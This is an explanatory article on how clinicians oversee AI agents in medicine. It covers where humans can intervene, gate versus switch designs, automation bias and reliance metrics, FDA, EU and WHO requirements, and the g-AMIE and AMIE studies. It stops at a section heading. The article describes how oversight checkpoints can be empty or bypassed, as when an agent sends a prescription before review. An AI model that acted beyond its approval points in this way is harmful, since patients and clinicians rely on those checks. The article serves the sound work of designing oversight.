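# How clinicians oversee, understand and trust AI agents in clinical work

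## What AI agents do in clinical work and where a human can intervene

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as the health record, instead of giving one answer. In clinical work, agents draft visit notes, interview patients, check treatment plans and prepare orders. In a few supervised pilots, including those in Utah, AI systems renew or issue prescriptions. Clinicians remain professionally responsible for the patient while software does more of the work. Whether they also keep control depends on what the agent does at each step and at which steps a person can still change the outcome.

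### From one answer to a sequence of actions

Hospitals have long used clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, warnings or patient-specific information for decisions they make. For example, a rule raises an alert when two drugs should not be taken together, or a trained model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. In both cases, the software produces one output, and nothing further happens until a clinician acts. A chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system that generates text, covers far more subjects, but it also produces one answer each time somebody types a question.

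An agent works in a loop. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes a system that observes information, chooses an action, uses a tool, receives the result and updates its next step in pursuit of a goal. The language model in such a system often executes nothing itself but outputs a structured request, such as one for the latest potassium result. The surrounding software, which Ahn calls the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The harness also holds the permissions and keeps the log, so it is the natural place for a hospital to set limits.

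Good tools make agents much more accurate. Ahn cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA models. But *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) points out that an agent can carry an error through a series of dependent actions before any person steps in, whereas a standalone model may produce a single flawed output.

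How much harm an agent's error can do depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to change. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, imagine an agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment to prevent blood clots). It retrieves the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring programme, all without altering the treatment. If the same agent were allowed to write orders, an error could do more harm, even though the model is the same.

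Researchers and vendors use the word "agent" loosely. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* does not count a system as agentic merely because it calls external tools or chains several model steps together. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) checked the systems in 28 published reports against a set of conditions. Each system had to take more than one action towards a goal and change a later step in response to information that arrived during the run. That information also had to lead the system to use an outside resource, change something in its surroundings or hand the case over. Thirteen reports met all the conditions, and only two of those evaluated nurses working live with the system.

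### A repeat prescription, step by step

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, requests another three months' supply through her clinic's patient portal. An AI agent opens her record and retrieves her current dose, her recent blood pressure readings and a kidney function test from fourteen months ago. It then asks her whether she takes the tablets every day, has felt dizzy or has started any other medicine. She replies that she has been taking ibuprofen daily for a sore knee. The ibuprofen isn't in her record because she bought it at a supermarket.

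The agent runs the longer list of medicines through an interaction checker, which returns a warning that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and that the combination can harm the kidneys. Without the ibuprofen, the agent would have prepared a routine renewal. Now it can pass the case to a clinician (escalation) or draft a shorter supply with a request for a new blood test. At the end, it either places the draft in a doctor's queue or sends the order straight to the pharmacy. Ordinary decision support would have provided only the warning, and only if someone had already entered ibuprofen in the record.

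| Stage | What a human can do | Type of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request arrives | Decide which drugs, patients and quantities the agent may handle, which parts of the record it may open, and which findings force an escalation | Set limits beforehand |
| Reading the record | Very little in the moment; access rules and the log have to do the work | Set limits beforehand, review afterwards |
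| Questioning the patient | Watch the conversation and take it over | Interrupt |
| Checking interactions | Look at any case that a serious warning has halted, and decide whether it goes on | Approve |
| Drafting the order | Sign, edit or reject the draft before anything reaches the pharmacy | Approve |
| Sending the order without a signature | Cancel it during a holding period | Interrupt |
| After the order has taken effect | Read the log, call the patient if something is wrong, change the rules for the next case | Review afterwards |

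A doctor's signature near the end of the process does not make up for every earlier error. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide for academic medical centres, warns about agents that act on stale data. If a doctor changed the woman's dose this morning but the agent's copy of the record dates from last night, every later step can run correctly on the wrong dose, and the draft that reaches the doctor will still look tidy.

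### Gates and switches

People usually describe these arrangements by saying that a human is "in" or "on" the loop, but different fields interpret these terms differently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop, or acts as a "gate", when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, or acts as a "switch", when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

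The two designs are easiest to tell apart when the doctor never opens the queue. If the order needs a signature, the woman runs short of tablets, but if it goes out after a two-hour window for objections, she gets three more months of lisinopril on top of the ibuprofen. An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts these designs on neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the scale treats the step between them as one more increment when it is a change of kind.

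Their definition does not cover how carefully the person pays attention. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when the doctor signs without reading, so a clinic can truthfully report a human in the loop and have no working check. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, conclude that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. One person can be both the human in the loop and the overseer, as when the doctor who signs each renewal is also expected to notice that the agent has begun to go wrong in general. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, because someone the process needs in order to run has less distance from it. They propose adding a reviewer elsewhere in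 the organisation who looks at patterns across many cases.

Forms of oversight also differ in timing. In **synchronous oversight**, a person monitors the agent as it works and can step in at once, like a nurse following the conversation about the knee. In **asynchronous oversight**, a clinician reviews the agent's work later, before or after it takes effect. Baum and Laux reserve this term for review that comes after decisions have taken effect and can only alter future ones, and they class a delayed check before release as synchronous "with latency". Whichever definition is used, the timing of the review matters because a doctor who clears a queue of drafts at six o'clock can still stop this woman's order, while a pharmacist who reads last week's log can only phone her and fix the rule. In **anticipatory oversight**, people set limits before the agent runs, such as barring automatic renewal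 when the last kidney test is more than a year old, and revise them as they learn how the agent behaves. Baum and Laux expect this form to become more important with agents, which may work too fast and at too large a scale for human reviewers to keep up.

Review after the fact also has a weakness, which Faas and colleagues observed in university teaching. They followed eight tutors for three months as the tutors checked conversation logs from an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect. The project fed their comments back into the system only once. A clinic would have the same problem if it reviewed logs but had no way to use the findings to change the agent's rules.

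*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sorts an agent's actions by their consequences. An agent may read the record without approval, but a clinician must attest a drafted message to a patient and explicitly approve every order and every change to the medication list. The guide accepts after-the-fact review (its narrower meaning of "on the loop") only when staff can readily reverse the action, there are too many actions to check individually, and anomalies surface before they do harm. A prescription renewal is easy to reverse only until the patient takes the medication. Public opinion in the United States also leans toward human review. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 17% were open to AI ordering prescription refills on its own, 53% wanted a final human review, and 21% did not want AI doing it at all.

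### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Even a well-placed checkpoint depends on the judgement of the person reviewing the agent's work. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem the system did not flag. A doctor who signs the full renewal with the ibuprofen listed in the draft shows the first form. A doctor shows the second form if the agent never asked about other medicines and the doctor, seeing no warning, does not ask either. A separate body of research examines how often clinicians miss such errors.

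The goal is **appropriate reliance**, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each row yields a rate:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
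- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

A hypothetical example shows why both rates are necessary. Two doctors each review 100 drafted renewals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and each rejects 10. Dr Adams rejects nine right drafts and one wrong one, so the over-reliance rate (wrong drafts accepted) is 90% and the under-reliance rate (right drafts rejected) is 10%. Dr Brown rejects two right drafts and eight wrong ones, so the over-reliance rate is 20% and the under-reliance rate is about 2%. Both doctors agreed with the agent 90% of the time, so an audit that counted only overrides, meaning decisions to reject or change what the system recommends, would give them the same result.

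A trust questionnaire would do no better. Following earlier research, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. In practice, the two do not always match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that one person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. A trust score also describes an attitude to the system as a whole, whereas appropriate reliance depends on telling good drafts from bad ones. Adams and Brown could therefore both rate their trust at four out of five even if one of them was better at telling the drafts apart.

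The four-cell table doesn't show whether a doctor who accepts right advice has judged it well or simply accepts everything. Some researchers therefore record the person's own decision before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the resulting measures. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer. These measures come closer to measuring discernment, but they are a poor fit for an agent's workflow because a doctor with a queue of finished drafts never writes down an answer first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide before seeing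 the advice, and 20 used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so their results should be applied to a busy clinic only with caution.

Both rates are harder to measure outside the laboratory, because they require somebody to know which advice was wrong, and nobody knows that when the clinician signs off. Hospitals can easily log overrides, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that they do, but it warns that an override rate near zero may mean either that the agent is excellent or that clinicians are approving its advice without scrutiny. To find out which, somebody has to check a sample of the cases independently afterwards.

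### What health systems run today

AI agents were nearly absent from health care at the end of 2025. KLAS Research found only one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed, according to HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025). In a study by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, published in January 2026, 43% of responding US health-care leaders were piloting or testing agents and 3% were using them live, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*. The live agents mostly did office work. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, told Becker's that its agent had triaged over 150,000 IT incidents in five months. HonorHealth in Arizona used agents for work closer to patients, including follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond the departments concerned.

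Later surveys in 2026 give higher totals. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* covers a poll of 250 US health-care leaders, in which 28% said their organisation had deployed agents. The poll was commissioned by Imprivata, which sells access-management software. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7% of 182 operators reported at least one live agent workflow, although the firm chose its panel and warns against reading the figure as a national rate. These surveys sampled different people, and respondents may well have counted different things as agents, so the differences between the figures don't reliably show growth.

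AI agents are much more common in administrative work than in clinical work. In a survey of 226 executives by Bessemer Venture Partners and Bain & Company, 67% reported semi-autonomous or fully autonomous agents in billing and revenue work, 49% in front-office operations and 4% in clinical work, according to TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts*. Clinicians do widely use another form of AI, tools that draft notes from recorded visits, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says saw broad adoption in 2025. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) places most commercial clinical products at its assistive or semi-autonomous levels, short of full autonomy. Research on the agents is limited. In the evidence map by Xu and colleagues, 20 of the 29 listed agents had no peer-reviewed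 evaluation, and none had reached a prospective study of its effect on clinical work.

Hospitals have yet to make most of their decisions about clinical agents, and there are three competing views on how to make them. The first is that a clinician should approve every consequential action before it takes effect. The second is that such approval means little unless the clinician has the knowledge, time and power to refuse. The third is that hospitals should let agents act without prior approval, one kind of task at a time, once the agents have performed well under audit.

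## Why some argue that a clinician should approve every consequential action

The first argument for requiring approval is that a clinician may know things about a patient that the record leaves out. A doctor who has looked after the woman on lisinopril for ten years may know that she stops taking her tablets whenever she feels well, or that she tends to play down her symptoms, even if her chart mentions neither. An agent can ask her about both, but it can't examine her, and if she types that everything is fine, it has little evidence to check her answer against.

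The doctor also owes the patient a duty of care. A doctor who approves a renewal must be able to justify it to her, to colleagues and, if it goes badly, to a licensing board that can end the doctor's career. The patient might be able to sue the company that sells the agent, but nobody there made a decision about her in particular, and the agent has no licence that a board could revoke.

Requiring approval also lets a clinician stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas reviewing the log afterward can only limit the harm. Some physicians objected to the Utah pilot because it lets software complete prescription renewals without a doctor.

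Some health systems already require a supervising physician to co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that nurse practitioners or junior doctors propose, as *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes. If those health systems let an AI agent send the same orders without a co-signature, they would give it more freedom than a junior doctor has.

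Consequential actions are those that change a patient's care, chiefly diagnoses, orders and personal advice. A doctor need not approve each question an agent asks or each laboratory result it opens. The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. Where doctors are scarce, approval may never come, as in a village clinic that uses AI because it has no doctor.

### What the FDA, the EU and the WHO ask for

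US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance and the EU AI Act both focus on whether a person is in a position to disagree with an AI system. Neither contains a general rule that a clinician must approve each action the system takes.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software may not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must offer recommendations without replacing the professional's judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

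Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, transcribed the FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data about the patient. It should present the most relevant information first, because a clinician given too much detail can't review much of it.

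Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. The agency has loosened other parts of its policy. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) says the January revision dropped time pressure and automation from the test of whether software merely supports a decision. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

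Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence first. The exemption depends on what the software enables a clinician to do, so its legal status stays the same even if a doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. An agent that sent the lisinopril order to the pharmacy by itself would very probably fall outside the exemption too, because it would replace the doctor's judgement.

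The FDA has not yet decided how it will treat agents beyond that. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), in which it proposed rating risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Software that talks to patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise its errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA took comments until 19 October, and Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

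In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many clinical tools, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Requiring a doctor to sign every order could meet these demands, but so could letting the system act by itself while a trained nurse can halt it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

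Hospitals now have longer to prepare, because the EU has amended the Act since Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules, including Article 14, will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, instead of the earlier date of 2 August 2027 given in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage, have until 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. Europe's medical device regulation still applies in the meantime, so makers of AI medical devices must still show that their products are safe.

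The World Health Organization comes closest to the approval view. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, recommends that humans remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system and people supervise it at points before and after the algorithm runs. The guidance has no legal force, and it doesn't list which decisions need a clinician's approval.

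### How g-AMIE holds back advice until a doctor signs

A developer who wants a doctor to approve all advice has to define advice and keep the agent from giving it before the doctor approves. Vedadi and colleagues at Google tried to do both with a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients by text. Their version, g-AMIE (for "guardrailed AMIE"), interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. They define such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation of tests, drugs, referrals or other steps tailored to that patient.

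A case goes through g-AMIE as follows:

1. An interviewing agent asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
2. Throughout the interview, a second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual advice, this agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting.
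3. A third agent writes a SOAP note, the standard clinical format: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message that would tell the patient the diagnosis and plan.
4. Later, a primary care physician opens the case in a "clinician cockpit", which the team designed with the help of ten physicians. The transcript appears beside the note and the draft message, so the physician can check a statement against the patient's own words. The physician can edit every part of the note and the message.
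5. The physician either signs the message, which releases it to the patient, or arranges a follow-up consultation because the case isn't clear enough.

The screening matters because patients ask what might be wrong with them. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE said it understood the worry but could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

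But questions are hard to distinguish from advice. In one case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. While building the system, the team had three people label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier dialogues, who agreed 80% of the time on whether a turn contained individual advice. A clinic that bases approval on this distinction will need its own rules for many such cases.

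### What happened when physicians reviewed its work

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scripted cases. In each case, a patient actor consulted separately by text with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians who, like g-AMIE, could not give advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written them. A separate panel of physicians scored most of the results, and an AI rater checked the diagnoses against the scripts.

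| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after the physician's review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

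The agent also covered 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers had listed, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. But it sometimes made things up, and in one note it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly for that reason, rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Such errors were about as common in its notes (12.5%) as misremembered details were in the human groups' notes (14.3% and 21%).

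Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with human clinicians gave the software an advantage. The clinicians had no training in text consultations of this kind. Doctors also learn to form a diagnosis while taking a history, so a ban on discussing the diagnosis may have disrupted their work. The study provides stronger evidence that an agent can prepare a case for review than that it outperforms doctors at interviewing patients in an ordinary clinic.

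The reviewing physicians' edits are more troubling for anyone who relies on approval. They improved the list of diagnoses in only four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the list in 12 cases when early-career physicians had written the notes, and in ten when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. The scoring panel also judged that the reviewers failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

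There are several possible reasons. A good draft leaves less room for improvement, and some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall back on a second measurement. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which the panel may have valued. The reviewers also had no training for the task. They did consistently correct invented details, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up. Because approval is mainly meant to stop the occasional dangerous mistake, an average score over 60 cases may also miss much of its value. Still, the study does not support the assumption that a physician's changes will usually improve an agent's draft.

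The whole study is also limited by its use of actors instead of real patients, cases with known answers, and a single rater to judge whether each interview had stayed free of advice. Reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly, and they might have decided differently with those options. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work.

### A physician watching every conversation

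*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes real patients' use of AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients were adults who had already booked an urgent care visit, and each chatted with AMIE about their problem up to five days beforehand. This version of AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to raise with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

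Because AMIE spoke to patients about diagnoses before anyone had approved its words, the researchers put the safeguard in the conversation itself. A specially trained internal medicine physician followed each chat live over a video call in which the patient shared the screen. The physician had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others;
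- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction;
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

The team paused after ten patients to check that the supervision was working, then continued until 100 patients had completed a chat. The supervisors stopped none of the chats but spoke up three times, either during the chat or at its end. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified which symptoms meant the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come.

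So the absence of safety stops doesn't mean there were no errors or gaps. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would have meant more than 40 stops across the 1,452 urgent visits that the practice scheduled during the study. The patients were also at lower risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Even so, two people had to leave the study mid-chat because their real reason for the visit was an excluded one, not the one in their chart. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

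Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each, to check AMIE's accuracy. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. The match was among the first three candidates in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The treating clinicians had also been sent AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced some of the final diagnoses used to judge it.

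Physicians tried to judge AMIE's and the clinicians' work without knowing whose it was. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. That difference fits the argument that doctors know things an agent doesn't, since the clinicians could examine the patient and read the health record, while AMIE had only the chat. The advantage may not be permanent, because a hospital could give a later version of AMIE access to the record.

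Patients' general attitudes towards AI became more positive after the chat and stayed that way after they had seen the clinician. But fewer than half felt that AMIE itself would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although most would use it again. The participants were paid volunteers who had a laptop or desktop computer and were younger on average than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

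The clinicians mostly liked the material they received when they had time to read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had not seen the transcript or summary before the visit. In the other 44, they rated the preparation helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Those interviewed compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, which a doctor would use but still check.

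### Replacing live supervision with a queue

The Boston study tested whether a clinic could run such conversations safely, and one supervisor per patient was a sensible precaution for that purpose. It would make little sense as a way to run a service, because it used more clinician time than an ordinary visit. A physician had to help some patients set up the video call, watch the whole chat and talk to the patient afterwards, and then a different clinician saw the patient anyway. Older patients' chats often took longest, because they typed slowly and had longer medication lists.

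Other live arrangements face the same shortage. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. One doctor could presumably follow several chats at once, but a doctor has to be on duty whenever patients are chatting.

Asynchronous review removes that requirement. A patient can talk to g-AMIE at night, and a physician can sign the case the next morning along with several others. The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study, though the exact saving is uncertain because the figures come from separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's long notes took slightly more time than reviewing the human groups' notes, and the physicians found it demanding.

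The Boston supervisors could speak up while the patient was still there, and two of their three remarks concerned possible emergencies. With an approval queue, a physician might not open the same case until the next morning, which may be too late. A clinic that relies on such a queue therefore needs a separate rule for urgent symptoms, under which the agent alerts a clinician or directs the patient to emergency care without waiting for approval.

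The queue also does not remove the limit on how many cases physicians can review. Each case still takes a physician's time, so if an agent doubles the number of patients it interviews, the clinic must find twice as many hours for review or spend half as long on each case.

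## Why some argue that a clinician's approval is not enough

If a clinic halves the time its doctors spend on each case, they may still sign every order, but a signature may be weaker evidence that the doctor reviewed the order carefully. Doctors raised this worry before hospitals had AI agents. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe and suggested design strategies to help clinicians stay vigilant. Critics writing in 2026 also ask what hospitals and developers owe the clinician who signs.

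### Moving responsibility from developers to doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that relying on a clinician's approval shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. This review is meant to keep patients safe while hospitals adopt AI quickly. In practice, they say, it makes doctors the "final guarantors" of systems whose workings they can't see, on top of patient care that already stretches their time and attention. Rejecting the AI's advice also takes extra work. In the article's example of a thyroid scan, a doctor who overrides the AI has to document and justify the decision.

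The burden on doctors is probably heaviest where no regulator has examined the software, because their check may be the only outside one. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments without regulation, and that the generative AI in primary care is often unregulated general-purpose software.

They also write that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. This overstates the FDA and EU rules, which mostly require that a person be able to disagree with the output. The argument still holds, because a hospital that chooses to require sign-off puts the same load on its doctors.

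*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) raises a different objection, pointing out that AI alone can outperform clinicians who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. If that held in ordinary care, a doctor's review might add little even under ideal conditions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object instead to the conditions under which doctors review AI, and question who should bear the burden of that review.

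### Harms that a single reviewer can't see

In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human review of medical AI offers "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. One of their three reasons, that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an output, overlaps with the BMJ argument. The other two would still apply if every doctor had ample time.

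Abulibdeh and colleagues say that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A biased model used on every ward of a hospital group can affect many more patients than one prejudiced doctor can. They also argue that a lone reviewer, who is assumed to be neutral, will miss intersectional harms, meaning harms to people in several disadvantaged groups at once.

A clinician who approves plans one at a time may see too few cases to notice that an agent fails one group of patients more often. Suppose an agent that writes discharge plans wrongly omits a home nursing visit for 10% of patients overall, but for 30% of women over 75 who need an interpreter. A doctor who signs plans for five such women a month would see one or two omissions a month instead of one every two months, and could easily put the difference down to chance. A hospital that pooled a year of records from 20 similar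 wards would have 1,200 such women and about 360 omissions instead of 120. It would still have to look at age, sex and language together, because an average for all older patients could hide the problem.

Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore propose remedies that go well beyond the individual doctor. Clinicians would treat AI as one input to their deliberations, communities would own governance bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability would shift towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Neither the BMJ article nor the Lancet article is an experiment, so the claim that reviewers miss errors depends on studies that measure how often they do.

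### Four conditions and one discharge plan

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. The commentary names four conditions for effective oversight that a hospital can check. The reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and have a practical way to intervene.

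In this invented case, only one of these is missing. An 81-year-old man comes into hospital after a fall. The ward team finds that one of his blood pressure tablets makes him dizzy when he stands, and stops it. Five days later, an AI agent writes his discharge plan and mistakenly lists the tablet as one to continue at home. A ward doctor reviews the plan before the patient leaves.

Suppose she has plenty of time, full authority and a working edit button, but doesn't know how the agent builds its medicine list. It copies the family doctor's record and often misses changes from the hospital stay, but she assumes that it uses the ward's drug chart. She checks the doses and interactions, finds nothing wrong and signs. Her medical training doesn't reveal the error, because the list is sensible for a man with high blood pressure. The hospital could have told her about this weakness, but there are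 other things that no clinician can check. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, for example, clinicians can't inspect the training data or detect, without help, that the patients or data have drifted away from what the system learned on.

The result is the same if she knows about the weakness but lacks time. Comparing a list with the drug chart takes her eight minutes, so properly checking the 12 plans she has to sign in the next half hour would take 96 minutes. She checks three and skims the other nine, including the man's.

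With enough time, she finds the tablet and refuses to sign. But she has no authority to stop the plan, because this hospital treats a junior doctor's objection as advice. A manager who needs the bed releases the plan without her, and the man goes home with the tablet. Formal authority may not be enough either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists willingness to act as a separate requirement. That willingness depends on how much risk people tolerate and how responsible they feel.

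In the last version, the hospital backs her decision and she deletes the tablet from the plan. But the agent already sent the prescription to the pharmacy when it finished the draft, so her edit changes only the letter to the family doctor. She has everything else she needs to intervene, but no working control for stopping the prescription. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise distinguishes an overseer's capability from whether an intervention is feasible, which depends partly on whether an action is available at that moment and whether it would address the risk.

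A similar real case occurred in London in 2025, according to the newsletter article *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*. An AI tool called Annie summarised a young man's hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina and added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, which he had never had. The NHS said that the staff member who reviewed the draft had spotted problems but became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. The NHS called it a one-off human error, but the errors stayed in the record even though the reviewer had noticed problems.

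The reviewer needs all four conditions at once, so even if each one usually holds, at least one can often be missing. If each condition held for 90% of plans, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66%.

### When the task outgrows the reviewer

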